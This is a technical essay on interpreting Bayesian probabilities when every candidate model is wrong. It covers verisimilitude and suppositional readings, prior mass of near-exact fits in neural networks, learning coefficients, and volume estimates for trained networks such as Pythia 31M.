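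Vassend argues that the measure of closeness depends on what the analyst wants to do. Suppose researchers model wind speed as a straight-line function of pressure. An engineer designing a structure to withstand storms wants the largest error anywhere in the pressure range to be small. Let x run from 0 to 1 as the pressure falls, and let the true curve start at height 0 with a slope between 0 and 1 everywhere. The gap between the curve and a line of slope 5 changes by at least 4 across the range, so the line's largest error is at least 2. A horizontal line at height 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. The steep line therefore cannot be the closest, so its probability is zero.

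Someone else might care only about the smallest distance between the line and the curve, which is zero if they cross. A line of slope 5 crosses the curve for a range of starting heights at least 4 units wide, while a horizontal line crosses it for a range at most 1 unit wide. By this measure, steep lines should get more probability.

Vassend argues that anyone who gives one hypothesis known to be false a higher probability than another must consider the first better in some respect, and that no single ranking of false hypotheses suits every purpose. Vassend concludes that practical purposes help determine which probabilities are rational, whereas Bayesian decision theory normally represents purposes only in a separate utility function.

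One could object that a person's purposes determine only which question to ask. "This line has the smallest maximum error" and "this line crosses the curve" are different statements, and people with the same knowledge could agree on the probability of each, whatever they wanted to build. Vassend rejects this objection because the probability has to be assigned to the line itself, which predicts data, and not to a statement about how the line ranks, which does not.

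### Whether Bayes' rule gives the probability of being closest

An analyst can give each hypothesis a prior equal to the probability that it is the closest and then apply Bayes' rule, but the resulting posterior may not be the probability that the hypothesis is closest. Suppose again that the analyst thinks the label 1 has some fixed chance, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. By KL divergence, A is the closest function if the chance is below 0.631, B if it is between 0.631 and 0.834, and C if it is above 0.834. The widths of these ranges are the functions' prior probabilities.

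After observing the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0, the analyst can update the distribution over chances and find the new probability of each range. Alternatively, the analyst can apply Bayes' rule to A, B and C, using the likelihood of the labels under each.

| Function | Prior probability of being closest | Posterior from the distribution over chances | Posterior from the likelihoods of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
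| A | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The last column is wrong if read as the probability that each function is the closest. The value for A is calculated as if the chance were exactly 1/2, but A is also the closest function when the chance is 0.6, which fits these labels better. With enough data the two calculations agree, because both put nearly all the probability on the best-in-class network.

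The prior has a similar problem. The architecture gives B a prior probability of 0.5, whereas this analyst thinks B has a 0.20 chance of being closest to the truth. The default Gaussian priors on network weights do not express anyone's opinion about which network is closest either.

If the analyst measures closeness by something other than KL divergence, even unlimited data may not lead Bayes' rule to the closest function. Suppose the true chance is 0.83 and the analyst cares about the absolute difference between probabilities. C is closer by this measure, with an error of 0.07 against 0.08 for B, but B has the lower KL divergence, 0.019 nats against 0.023. After 100,000 data points, the log odds favour B by 444 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 130, so the analyst becomes almost certain of B even though C is closer by the chosen measure.

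The standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule assume that a hypothesis's probability is the probability that it is true. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, Vassend therefore suggests that it may sometimes be rational to use another rule, or a measure of evidence other than the likelihood. Vassend (2022), in *Justifying the norms of inductive inference*, takes the stricter view that Bayesian inference does not apply when none of the hypotheses is true.

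### Supposing that the class contains the truth

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, keeps the word "true" but makes every probability conditional. p(θ) is the degree of belief one would have in θ if one supposed that some member of the class correctly describes the system. Vassend's 2016 paper illustrates the idea with a coin in a locked cabinet, where the probability that the coin would land heads if someone tossed it is 0.5, even if nobody ever does.

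This resembles the conditional posterior p(w | D, M), but textbooks define a conditional probability as the ratio p(θ and M)/p(M), which is 0/0 if M is certainly false. Sprenger instead follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey in treating supposition as basic. One imagines that M is true and asks what to believe in that case. Ramsey had people add the supposition to what they already know, but Sprenger lets it override any conflicting knowledge.

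The difference between learning that a network is exactly correct and supposing it can matter even when p(M) is small but positive. Someone who learned it would probably infer that another network had generated the labels, as happens in some experiments. They need not infer this if they only suppose, contrary to fact, that the labels of ordinary photographs follow one of the networks.

Supposing that a hypothesis is correct fixes the likelihoods. If we suppose that B is correct, for example, everyone should give the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0 the same probability, 0.1055. But the supposition does not fix the prior. Vassend objected that Sprenger gave no guidance on how to evaluate such probabilities. Sprenger accepts the point but does not regard it as a fault. Sprenger's account is meant to fit several ways of choosing a prior, including personal judgement, social convention and Vassend's own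 proposal, closeness to the truth.

Vassend fills the gap with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have been the case. In a simplified version of the theory, "if P were true, Q would be true" is true if, among the possible worlds where P holds, Q holds in the one most similar to ours. The counterfactual probability of B is then the probability that B is correct in the one most similar to ours among the worlds where A, B or C is correct.

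According to *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, the counterfactual and verisimilitude readings can be translated into each other. A ranking of worlds by similarity to the actual world gives a ranking of hypotheses, if we rank each hypothesis by the most similar world in which it is true. We can also go the other way and rank each world by the highest-ranked hypothesis that is true in it. A hypothesis B is then closest to the truth exactly when B is true in the most similar world where some member of the class is true, so both readings give B the same probability. If the ranking of hypotheses depends on our purposes, so does the ranking of worlds.

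Niiniluoto (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, considers this intuition basically correct but says that the technical details need elaboration and correction, and points to the tools in the 1987 book *Truthlikeness*. An earlier paper, *Explanation by Idealized Theories* (Niiniluoto, 2018), connects the same two ideas for scientific laws. It argues that an idealised law can be true, or close to the truth, if it is read as a statement about what would happen under the idealised conditions.

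Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, finds structural problems with the appeals in Lewis's theory to both "the most" and "similar". For instance, if B and C were equally close to the truth, there would be no single most similar world. Sprenger's likelihoods avoid this difficulty because B gives the label 1 the same chance in every world where B is correct.

### Acting on the probabilities

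In the online discussion under *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (Ngo, 2024), participants objected to both readings. One complaint was that a hypothesis with a high probability of being the closest might be arbitrarily bad when it is not the closest. Suppose network F has a 60% probability of being closer to the truth than network G. F has an excess loss of 0.01 nats if it is closer and 20 nats otherwise, while G has an excess loss of 0.02 nats in either case. F's expected excess loss is about 8 nats, so G is the better network to use even though F is more likely to be closer.

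The closest hypothesis can also be a poor approximation to the truth. The philosopher of science Abner Shimony suggested that every seriously proposed hypothesis should get enough prior probability to have a chance of acceptance. Paul Teller replied that it is a factual matter whether such hypotheses are more likely than others to include close approximations to the truth. In *Vindication*, Shimony partly concedes this, appeals to the record of past inquiry, and argues that excessive scepticism would prevent people from learning anything. For neural networks, the relevant evidence of a good approximation is low loss on held-out data, not a high posterior probability.

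The other objection was that neither reading gives a clear reason to maximise expected value. Expected value ordinarily weights each outcome by the probability that it will happen. Suppose that a bet costs 70 pence and pays £1 if the next label is 1. Assuming that A, B or C is correct, the original posterior gives that label a probability of 0.736, so the bet looks favourable. The analyst who considers every chance equally plausible beforehand gives it 0.667 and should decline. Averaging the functions' predictions, weighted by this analyst's probabilities that each is closest, gives 0.681, which is closer to 0.667 but still doesn't match the analyst's beliefs.

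Sprenger agrees that such a posterior does not commit anyone to a bet. An engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone knows that air resistance also matters and adjusts the answer using experience and judgement. Sprenger wants people to treat Bayesian models the same way, and leaves open how to apply a model's conclusions to the world, since users of every idealised model face that problem. This view gives the probabilities a clear meaning but largely concedes the objection about acting on them.

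### A posterior of 0.9 on a region of weights

Suppose a network's posterior puts 0.9 of its probability on a region R of weight space. The standard reading is that some network in R is exactly correct with 90% probability, which cannot be right if p(M | D) is below 0.9, as it presumably is for any real network.

On the verisimilitude reading with KL divergence, there is a 90% probability that some network in R computes the best-in-class function. This reading requires R to include all relabelled copies of its networks. The prior must represent beliefs about which function is closest to the truth, and there must be enough data for Bayes' rule to give roughly the right answer. A Gaussian prior chosen by default does not represent such beliefs, so 0.9 is at best a rough guide, though the prior matters less with enough data.

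The suppositional reading requires much less. On this reading, a 90% posterior probability for R means that if we repeatedly drew weights from the prior and let each resulting network generate labels for the training inputs, 90% of the runs that reproduced the observed labels would have weights in R. In the small example, about 87 of every 1,000 runs would produce the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0, and B would be the network in about 53 of those, which gives its posterior probability of 0.61. If the analyst has computed the posterior correctly, this statement is true whatever process produced the real labels. It is the safest interpretation of the probability, but it describes imaginary data sources and gives no assurance about predictions for real ones.

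For someone who follows Gelman and Shalizi, the 0.9 is simply the share of the averaged prediction that comes from networks in R.

On all these readings except the standard one, a network's probability depends on which other networks are in the class. With enough data from a process that produces label 1 with probability 0.8, C's posterior probability is close to 1 if the class is {A, C} and close to 0 if the class also includes B.

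## How much prior mass exact and near-exact fits receive

Regions of weight space that fit real data often receive an extremely small share of the prior. A share such as 10⁻³⁰¹ can result from a poor prior, but a long data set or the requirement of an exact match can also be enough to produce it.

### Counting functions

The simplest calculation ignores the weights and assigns equal prior probability to every function from inputs to yes-or-no labels. Half of these functions label the first training example correctly, half of those also label the second correctly, and so on, so the functions that fit all k labels have a prior mass of 2⁻ᵏ. For 1,000 labels, that is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The functions that get at least 900 of the 1,000 labels right have a larger but still tiny mass of about 10⁻¹⁶¹.

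An analyst with this prior learns nothing about the labels of new inputs. Exactly half of the functions that fit the training set give the label 1 to any particular new input, so the predicted probability stays at 1/2 however many labels the analyst has seen.

The mass of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ reflects the same failure. The mass of the exact fits is again the evidence, which equals the product of the probabilities that the averaged prediction gives each label after updating on the earlier ones. With the even prior, every factor in this product is 1/2. If another prior gave the exact fits a mass of 10⁻⁵⁰, the typical factor would be 0.89, which is good prediction. The typical factor per label is therefore more informative than the total mass.

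Priors over network weights spread probability very unevenly across functions. In the seven-input experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues, the most common functions had a probability of very roughly 10⁻¹⁰ or more, compared with about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under an even prior. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that if the function that produced the training labels has prior mass p, drawing random networks until one fits all the labels takes at most 1/p draws on average. When that function is simple, p can be large enough to make the search short, even if there are so many possible functions that it looks hopeless.

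### Shrinking the tolerance to zero

If a network outputs probabilities that vary continuously with its weights, the exact fits usually have no mass at all, so an analyst has to allow some tolerance. Let K(w) measure how far the network with weights w is from a target, with K(w) = 0 for an exact match. K(w) can be the excess of the training loss over its minimum, the excess expected loss over the best-in-class network, or the KL divergence from a reference network. The tolerance set contains all weights with K(w) ≤ ε, and V(ε) is its prior mass. In other words, V(ε) is the probability that a network drawn from the prior matches the target to within ε. (Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, use the name "loss sublevel set" for the weights whose training loss is at most ε.)

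Two models with two weights each show how differently V(ε) can behave. In both, the prior on each weight is uniform between −1 and 1. The first model takes two inputs and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The second takes one input and outputs w₁w₂x, which makes it about the smallest possible two-layer network. Suppose the correct output is always 0 and the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error is then w₁² + w₂² for the first model and w₁²w₂² for the second.

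For w₁² + w₂², the tolerance set is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε and the area of the square is 4, so

V(ε) = πε/4

For w₁²w₂², write t for √ε. The tolerance set contains the weights whose product is between −t and t. By symmetry, it is enough to consider weights between 0 and 1. If w₁ is at most t, any w₂ is close enough, which contributes a mass of t. If w₁ is larger than t, then w₂ can be at most t/w₁. Adding this up for w₁ from t to 1 contributes −t ln t. The total is

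V(ε) = t(1 − ln t)

| Tolerance ε | Mass for w₁² + w₂² | Mass for w₁²w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 0.33 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.056 | 714 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0079 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0010 | 130,000 |

Exact matches have zero prior mass in both models. The model that adds matches the target exactly only at (0, 0), and a point has no area. The model that multiplies matches it wherever either weight is zero, but these weights form two crossing lines, which also have no area. However, a random draw is 714 times as likely to come within 0.0001 of the target in the model that multiplies as in the model that adds.

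### The scaling law

Both formulas are cases of a general law. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is the multiplicity and c is a positive constant. They are the same λ and m that appear in the formula for the free energy. λ is always a fraction, and m is a whole number between 1 and the number of weights. For w₁² + w₂², the mass πε/4 has this form with λ = 1 and m = 1. For w₁²w₂², substituting √ε for t gives ½√ε(−ln ε) + √ε. The part with the logarithm eventually dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

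The law describes a limit, and V(ε) can approach it slowly. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the dominant part of the second formula gives a mass of 0.046, whereas the full formula gives 0.056. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the dominant part is still about 10% too low.

If m = 1, halving a small tolerance divides the mass by 2^λ, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve the error. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights, making the tolerance ten times smaller would divide the mass by 10⁵⁰⁰ if the model were regular (λ = 500), and by 10⁵⁰ if λ were 50.

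These bits have a practical meaning. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a data set by first describing a network and then encoding the data with that network's predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a code in which a description accurate to within ε takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, so networks with more volume around them have shorter descriptions. (They also show that the best tolerance for n data points is of the order of 1/n.)

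The law holds if the prior is smooth and positive and K(w) is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series around every point. ReLU has a corner at zero, so networks that use it can break this condition. One example is the earlier network with two ReLU units, when its weights have a uniform prior from −1 to 1, all inputs are positive, and the label 1 has a true probability of 1/2. If both weights are negative, both units output zero and the network gives exactly the right probability. The exactly correct weights therefore fill a quarter of the square, and V(ε) approaches 1/4 instead of 0.

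### Why redundant weights lower λ

In a regular model with d weights, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from a single best point. Keeping the loss within ε of its minimum restricts each weight to a range whose width is proportional to √ε. The volume of the region within this tolerance is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so the exponent λ is d/2.

A weight that does not affect the output adds nothing to λ. With the loss w₁² on the same square, w₂ can take any value, so V(ε) is √ε and λ is 1/2, even though there are two weights. More generally, if the output near the best weights depends on only r independent combinations of the weights, and the loss is quadratic in those, λ is r/2. Levine attributes most of the reduction in λ to directions in which the weights change but the network's predictions do not.

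With the loss w₁²w₂², each weight is redundant only when the other is zero. The tolerance set consists of a strip around each axis. Away from the origin, each strip's width is proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. The strips widen towards the origin, and this extra area produces the logarithm in the formula.

A loss that rises more slowly than a quadratic lowers λ further. *The Local Learning Coefficient* gives the example w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4. On the same square, V(ε) is 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2), or 0.19 at ε = 0.0001. The strip around w₁ = 0 has a width proportional to √ε. The strip around w₂ = 0 is wider, with a width proportional to ε^(1/4), and it determines λ. Because the two strips no longer shrink at the same rate, no logarithm appears and m = 1.

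Few losses are simple products of powers like these, but the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka proved that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss into this form, patch by patch. For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is always positive, and *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that the theory still works with such a factor. The new coordinates distort areas, so a small region at (u, v) covers |u| times its own area in the original square. The remaining factor u² is below ε when u is between −√ε and √ε, and adding up |u| over that range gives a total proportional to ε, so λ = 1, as before. Without the area factor |u|, the total would be proportional to √ε, and λ would be 1/2. Infinitely many changes of coordinates work, and they all give the same λ and m.

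Steepness affects only the constant c. If the loss w₁² + w₂² becomes 100 times as steep, its tolerance set shrinks by a factor of 100 at every ε, but λ stays at 1. Redundancy therefore matters more than steepness when the tolerance is small enough, as Urdshals and colleagues emphasise.

A region of weight space with a lower λ may have more mass only when the tolerance ε is very small. Suppose one region has mass ε⁵ and another has mass 10⁻⁶ε⁴. The second has the lower λ, but its mass is larger only when ε is below 10⁻⁶. In a large network, the constant factor c could differ between regions by far more than a factor of a million, so comparing regions at a realistic tolerance requires V(ε) itself as well as λ.

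### Counting weight settings in small networks

If each weight can only be −1 or 1, V(ε) is the number of settings within the tolerance divided by the total number of settings. In *Density of states in neural networks*, Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) estimated how many settings give each possible number of training errors, using networks with at most one hidden layer. Checking every setting is infeasible even for tiny networks. A network with 100 weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, which would take more than 10¹³ years to check at one per nanosecond.

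They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings produce each number of errors. It always accepts a move to a number of errors with a lower estimate. If the new estimate is higher, it accepts the move with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one. Each visit raises the estimate for that number of errors, which makes the walk less likely to return to it. The walk therefore reaches even the extremely rare settings with no errors. Once it has visited all the error counts about equally often, the algorithm reduces the amount by which each visit raises an estimate and starts another round. The estimates must add up to the total number of settings, which fixes their scale.

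With two classes and a single layer of weights, reversing the sign of every weight reverses every predicted label, so exactly as many settings get every label right as get every label wrong. Pakman and colleagues have since applied a parallel version of the algorithm to networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, counting settings by their accuracy on both training and test data.

### The neighbourhood of a trained language model

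Networks with millions of continuous weights need a different method. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from a trained network and estimate the prior mass of the weights around it that behave almost identically, where the prior is the distribution used to initialize the weights before training. They measure the difference in behaviour by the KL divergence between the trained network's predictions and those of a nearby network, averaged over held-out inputs. The trained network has zero divergence from itself, so it counts as an exact match whatever its loss on real data.

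Their neighbourhood contains every weight vector that one can reach from the trained network in a straight line without the divergence exceeding ε at any point on the way. Mathematicians call this shape a star domain. To estimate its size, Scherlis and Belrose

1. choose a random direction in weight space;
2. search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches ε;
3. calculate how much prior mass the neighbourhood would have if it extended equally far in every direction;
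4. repeat this for 100 or more directions and average the results.

Under a uniform prior, the mass in step 3 is proportional to rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. But some neighbourhoods have infinite volume. In a data set of handwritten digits, for instance, several pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the predictions. A Gaussian prior avoids the problem because its total mass is 1.

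The average in step 4 is correct in principle but almost always too low in practice, because each direction's length is raised to the power n. In a network with a million weights, a direction that is 1% longer counts for 10⁴³²¹ times as much. Nearly all the mass can lie in rare, long directions that a sample of a few hundred will miss. Averaging over more directions helps little, since the estimate stays close to the largest value in the sample.

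A large overestimate is very unlikely. The estimate is never negative and its average is the true mass, so by Markov's inequality the probability of overestimating by a factor of 10ᵏ or more is at most 10⁻ᵏ. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat the result as a lower bound on the mass, and when two valid versions of the method disagree, the larger result is more accurate.

Sampling flat directions more often, and correcting for the uneven sampling, improved the estimate. Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, and this average indicates which weights the loss is least sensitive to. The older method had underestimated volumes by millions of orders of magnitude. Unexpectedly, in a small network with 4,810 weights, the full matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence was much worse for choosing directions than its diagonal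 alone.

Their best-known figure is for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that a random draw from the distribution of its starting weights has about a 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) chance of landing in the neighbourhood of the trained model, where the divergence from that model is within 0.01 nats. The denominator is 1 followed by about 360 million zeros. They measured the divergence on 20 texts totalling 10,926 tokens (words and word fragments).

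Multiplying the exponent by log₂ 10, or about 3.32, gives 1.2 billion bits, which is about 150 megabytes, or 39 bits per weight. The probability is about the same as if each of the 31 million weights independently had a 1 in 400 billion chance of being right.

The estimate of 39 bits per weight can exceed the storage size of a weight, often 32 bits or fewer, because the two measure different things. Prior mass depends on where the neighbourhood lies as well as on how precisely the weights must match. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight that training has moved five standard deviations from the centre adds about 18 bits regardless of precision, whereas a standard number format needs no extra bits for it. The 39 bits are also probably an overestimate, because the method underestimates the mass.

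The tolerance accounts for a relatively small part of the total. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance ε, the prior mass scaled roughly as ε^(n/2), as it would in a regular model. At that rate, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 nats would add about 15.5 million to the exponent of 360 million. They suspect that the rate is partly an artefact, because it conflicts with other estimates of λ for neural networks and their method barely detects very flat directions.

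The figure covers only one neighbourhood, but a random draw could produce the same behaviour elsewhere in weight space. Relabelled copies of the network make little difference on this scale. A network with six hidden layers of 1,024 units has about 10^15,800 relabellings. Even if every copy had a separate neighbourhood of equal mass, the exponent would fall only from 360,000,000 to about 359,984,000. Nobody knows how much mass lies in regions that compute nearly the same function in other ways, or that connect to the trained network only by a curved path.

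The probability of drawing a language model as good as Pythia 31M may be far higher than this figure, because another network could have an equally low loss and still make predictions that differ from Pythia's by more than 0.01 nats. The tolerance set for the loss includes all such networks.

Training succeeds because it follows the slope of the loss instead of drawing weights at random. The shape of the low-loss region also helps. Larsen and colleagues restricted training to random d-dimensional slices of weight space that passed through the starting weights. As d increased, the chance of reaching a given training loss rose sharply from almost 0 to almost 1. In networks with about 20,000 to 270,000 weights, this happened when d was still a small fraction of the number of weights. They explain this by the width of the low-loss region as seen from the starting point. A region can fill almost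 none of the space and still be wide enough for a random slice to hit it, just as a large sheet placed at random in a room will often cross a wire stretched from wall to wall.

### Networks that generalise badly

If two regions fit the training data equally well, their posterior odds equal the ratio of their prior masses. When the masses have base-10 exponents in the millions, a 0.1% difference between the exponents means odds of at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. The odds depend only on the relative masses, so the posterior favours networks that generalise well if those that generalise badly have smaller neighbourhoods.

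Scherlis and Belrose tested this with a 3.4-million-weight version of ConvNeXt, an image classifier. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and a second, "poisoned" copy on the same data with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still had a low training loss but did worse on new images. They then estimated the prior mass of the neighbourhood around each network, using a tolerance of 0.01 nats on 1,024 held-out images and sampling 1,000 directions for the final comparison. Both estimates had negative exponents in the millions. The poisoned network's neighbourhood had less mass, whether or not the sampling favoured flat directions.

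For much of the training run, the poisoned network had the larger neighbourhood. Its neighbourhood became the smaller of the two only at around 30,000 steps, about when the loss on ordinary held-out images and the loss on the poisoning images diverged strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poisoning at first just slowed learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger neighbourhood. In Pythia, too, the neighbourhood shrank throughout training. A network that generalises badly because it has learned very little can therefore have a large neighbourhood.

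Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, obtained similar results for poisoned networks with the older method, which measures volume without a prior. Mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set were enough to noticeably reduce the volume, except in a few runs on CIFAR-10. They warn that a single sampled direction along a rare flat axis can make the smaller of two regions look larger. Similarly, Scherlis and Belrose's uncorrected estimate for the normal ConvNeXt depended almost entirely on one extreme sample.

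Fan and colleagues also trained some networks on a small part of the MNIST digits and others on more of the data, then measured the volume of each network's region using the training loss on the small part. The networks trained on more data had smaller regions but were much more accurate on new digits. So among networks that fit a small data set, a larger volume can go with worse predictions. As that data set grows, the inaccurate networks' regions shrink faster, so the accurate networks can eventually have the larger ones.

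These comparisons are between individual networks, but the posterior depends on the total mass of each kind of network. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions with similar accuracy can together outweigh one large region.

EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, later tested it as a practical tool, with discouraging results. In one study, it trained small networks on modular addition (addition with wrap-around, as on a clock). Networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother alternative, had similar neighbourhood sizes, but more of the GELU networks learned to generalise. In another study, EleutherAI tried to use small neighbourhoods to identify inputs on which a model was behaving abnormally. This method scored 0.38 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

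## Defining the class by a loss threshold

Bushnaq proposed replacing "one of these networks is exactly correct" with a claim that an analyst could believe beforehand, such as "one of these networks might get an average loss below 1.1 on held-out data". Such a claim could mean several things, which differ in how likely they are and in what evidence would settle them.

### What a threshold claim could mean

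The weakest version is an existence claim, that some network in the class has an expected loss below the threshold. A single example is enough to establish it. The analyst trains a network and measures its average loss on n held-out examples. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, gives a standard margin of error for this measurement. If the loss on each example is between 0 and C, and the examples are independent and played no part in choosing the network, the network's expected loss exceeds its measured average by more than

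C √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at most δ. For losses of up to 10 nats, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.048 nats. A network that averages 1.05 nats therefore passes a threshold of 1.1 with 99% confidence.

Refuting an existence claim is harder, because a failed search does not rule out the networks that nobody tried. The clearest refutation would show that the labels are too random for any network to meet the threshold. If predicting with the true probabilities gives an expected loss of 1.2 nats per label, no network can have an expected loss of 1.1.

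A class can be certain to contain a low-loss network without helping the analyst choose one. In the problem with seven yes-or-no inputs, the class of all 2¹²⁸ functions must contain one that makes no errors, whatever rule produced the labels, but knowing this does not help anyone find that function or predict a single label. Adding networks to a class makes it more likely to contain a low-loss network but also gives the analyst more networks to choose from.

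A stronger version of the existence claim is that a network drawn at random from the prior passes, meaning that its loss is below the threshold. The probability of this is the total prior mass of the networks that pass. In the class {A, B, C}, with a true probability of 0.8 for the label 1 and a threshold of 0.55 nats, B and C pass, so the probability is 0.75. For large networks, this probability can be as small as the estimates of V(ε) for Pythia, even when the existence claim is known to be true because a trained network passes.

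The claim could also mean that the true distribution lies within some KL divergence ε of the class. A loss threshold does not determine whether this is true, because a network's expected loss is its KL divergence from the truth plus a loss that no network can avoid. If the label is 1 with probability 1/2, A is exactly correct even though its expected loss is 0.693 nats. C has an expected loss of only 0.105 nats when the label is always 1, but all of that loss is divergence from the truth.

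To measure the divergence, an analyst has to estimate the unavoidable loss. This is easy if the same input occurs many times, because the label frequencies then approximate the true probabilities. It is much harder if each photograph or sentence occurs once, with one label. In *Discussion on article "Bayesian inference with misspecified models" by Stephen G. Walker*, De Blasi suggests multiplying each candidate distribution by an adjustable correction function and estimating the correction that the best candidate needs. A joint posterior on candidates and corrections would not work, because any candidate, however bad, matches the truth after a suitable correction. De Blasi therefore updates the candidates without corrections and estimates the correction for each candidate separately. The method is for distributions over a single real number, which are far simpler than distributions over images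 or text.

### Why a threshold claim has no likelihood

Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data given each hypothesis, and a threshold claim does not determine that probability. For example, if the label 1 has a fixed chance, the claim that B has an expected loss of at most 0.55 nats is true for every chance from 0.761 to 1. The labels 1, 1, 1 and 0 have a probability of 0.105 if the chance is 0.761 and 0 if it is 1. The claim is also true of a process that endlessly repeats 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, since B's average loss on it is 0.507 nats, and this process assigns the four labels a probability of 1.

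In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, Vassend objects to a similar proposal, in which someone who knows that B is false assigns a probability to "B is the best hypothesis" instead of to B. B gives the next label a probability of 3/4, but the proposition that B is best gives it no particular probability. The prior would then apply to one set of hypotheses and the likelihood to another, so Bayes' rule could not combine them.

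Vassend makes the same criticism of the statistician Stephen Walker, whose *Bayesian inference with misspecified models* (2013) defends using Bayes' rule with a model that is wrong. In Walker's account, the prior is about which parameter value minimises the divergence from the truth, but the likelihood is still the model's probability of the data if a parameter value is exactly correct. Vassend acknowledges that Walker is aware of the problem. De Blasi explains that Walker treats the model's predictions as a sequence of guesses and justifies the procedure by showing that the posterior eventually concentrates on the best value. That supports the procedure only when data are plentiful.

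The objection also applies to thresholds. "B is within 0.05 nats of the truth" and "B is the best hypothesis" both describe how B relates to the true process without specifying that process. An existence claim is even less specific because it does not identify a network.

Vassend also objects that such propositions lose a useful property of statistical models. If a coin has a known bias, earlier tosses give no information about later ones. This need not hold if one knows only that a certain bias is the best hypothesis. The threshold claim about B also loses this property. Suppose the chance that a label is 1 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.761 to 1. The probability that the first label is 1 is then 0.881, but if that label is 0, the probability that the second is 1 falls to 0.841. If B were exactly correct, both probabilities would be 0.75.

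An analyst can give threshold claims a probability by putting a prior on the true process. If the analyst considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the claim about B has a prior probability of 0.24, which rises to 0.34 after the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, 2017) takes this approach in a general setting. It puts a flexible prior on the unknown distribution of the data and defines the parameter of interest as the one that minimises expected loss under that distribution. Its method repeatedly gives the data points random weights and finds the parameter with the lowest weighted loss, so for a neural network each posterior sample would require a new training run.

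*Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters* (2012), a reply to Walker, instead obtains a likelihood from an estimator. In many models, even wrong ones, the parameter value that best fits a large data set has a roughly Gaussian distribution around the best value in the class, with a width given by a standard formula called the sandwich variance. The analyst can then treat the fitted value as the observation and calculate how probable it is for each possible best value. The formula assumes a regular model, and neural networks are not regular.

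### The evidence of a tolerance set

A simpler remedy is to spread probability over the networks that pass the threshold. Let T be a tolerance set with prior mass V(ε). If the analyst restricts the prior to T and divides by V(ε) so that the probabilities sum to one, the evidence of the set is

p(D | T) = (1/V(ε)) × ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw, integrated over T

This is the average likelihood of the networks in T. It depends on the weighting as well as on which networks are in T, so the threshold alone does not determine it.

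The set {B, C} contains the functions within 0.05 nats of a true chance of 0.8. Suppose the data are twelve labels, eight 1s and four 0s. The likelihoods are 2.44 in 10,000 for A, 3.91 in 10,000 for B and 0.43 in 10,000 for C. The architecture's prior gives B twice the prior probability of C because two weight vectors compute B. Another analyst might give the two functions equal prior probability.

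| Hypothesis | Weight on B | Weight on C | Evidence (× 10⁻⁴) | Ratio to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 1 |
| B or C, architecture's weighting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.75 | 1.13 |
| B or C, equal weighting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.17 | 0.89 |

The data slightly favour the tolerance set over A under the architecture's weighting and slightly favour A under equal weighting. Both weightings are compatible with the correct function being B or C.

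Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, avoids choosing a weighting by using the highest likelihood in each set. Zhang starts from two axioms. The first is that if every member of one set has a higher likelihood than every member of another, the data support the first set over the second. The second is that if the data support a narrow claim over a rival, they also support any broader claim that the narrow one implies. It follows that the data support whichever set contains the member with the highest likelihood. Zhang also proposes measuring the strength of support by the ratio of the two sets' highest likelihoods, although this does not follow from the axioms. For {B, C} against A, the ratio is 1.60.

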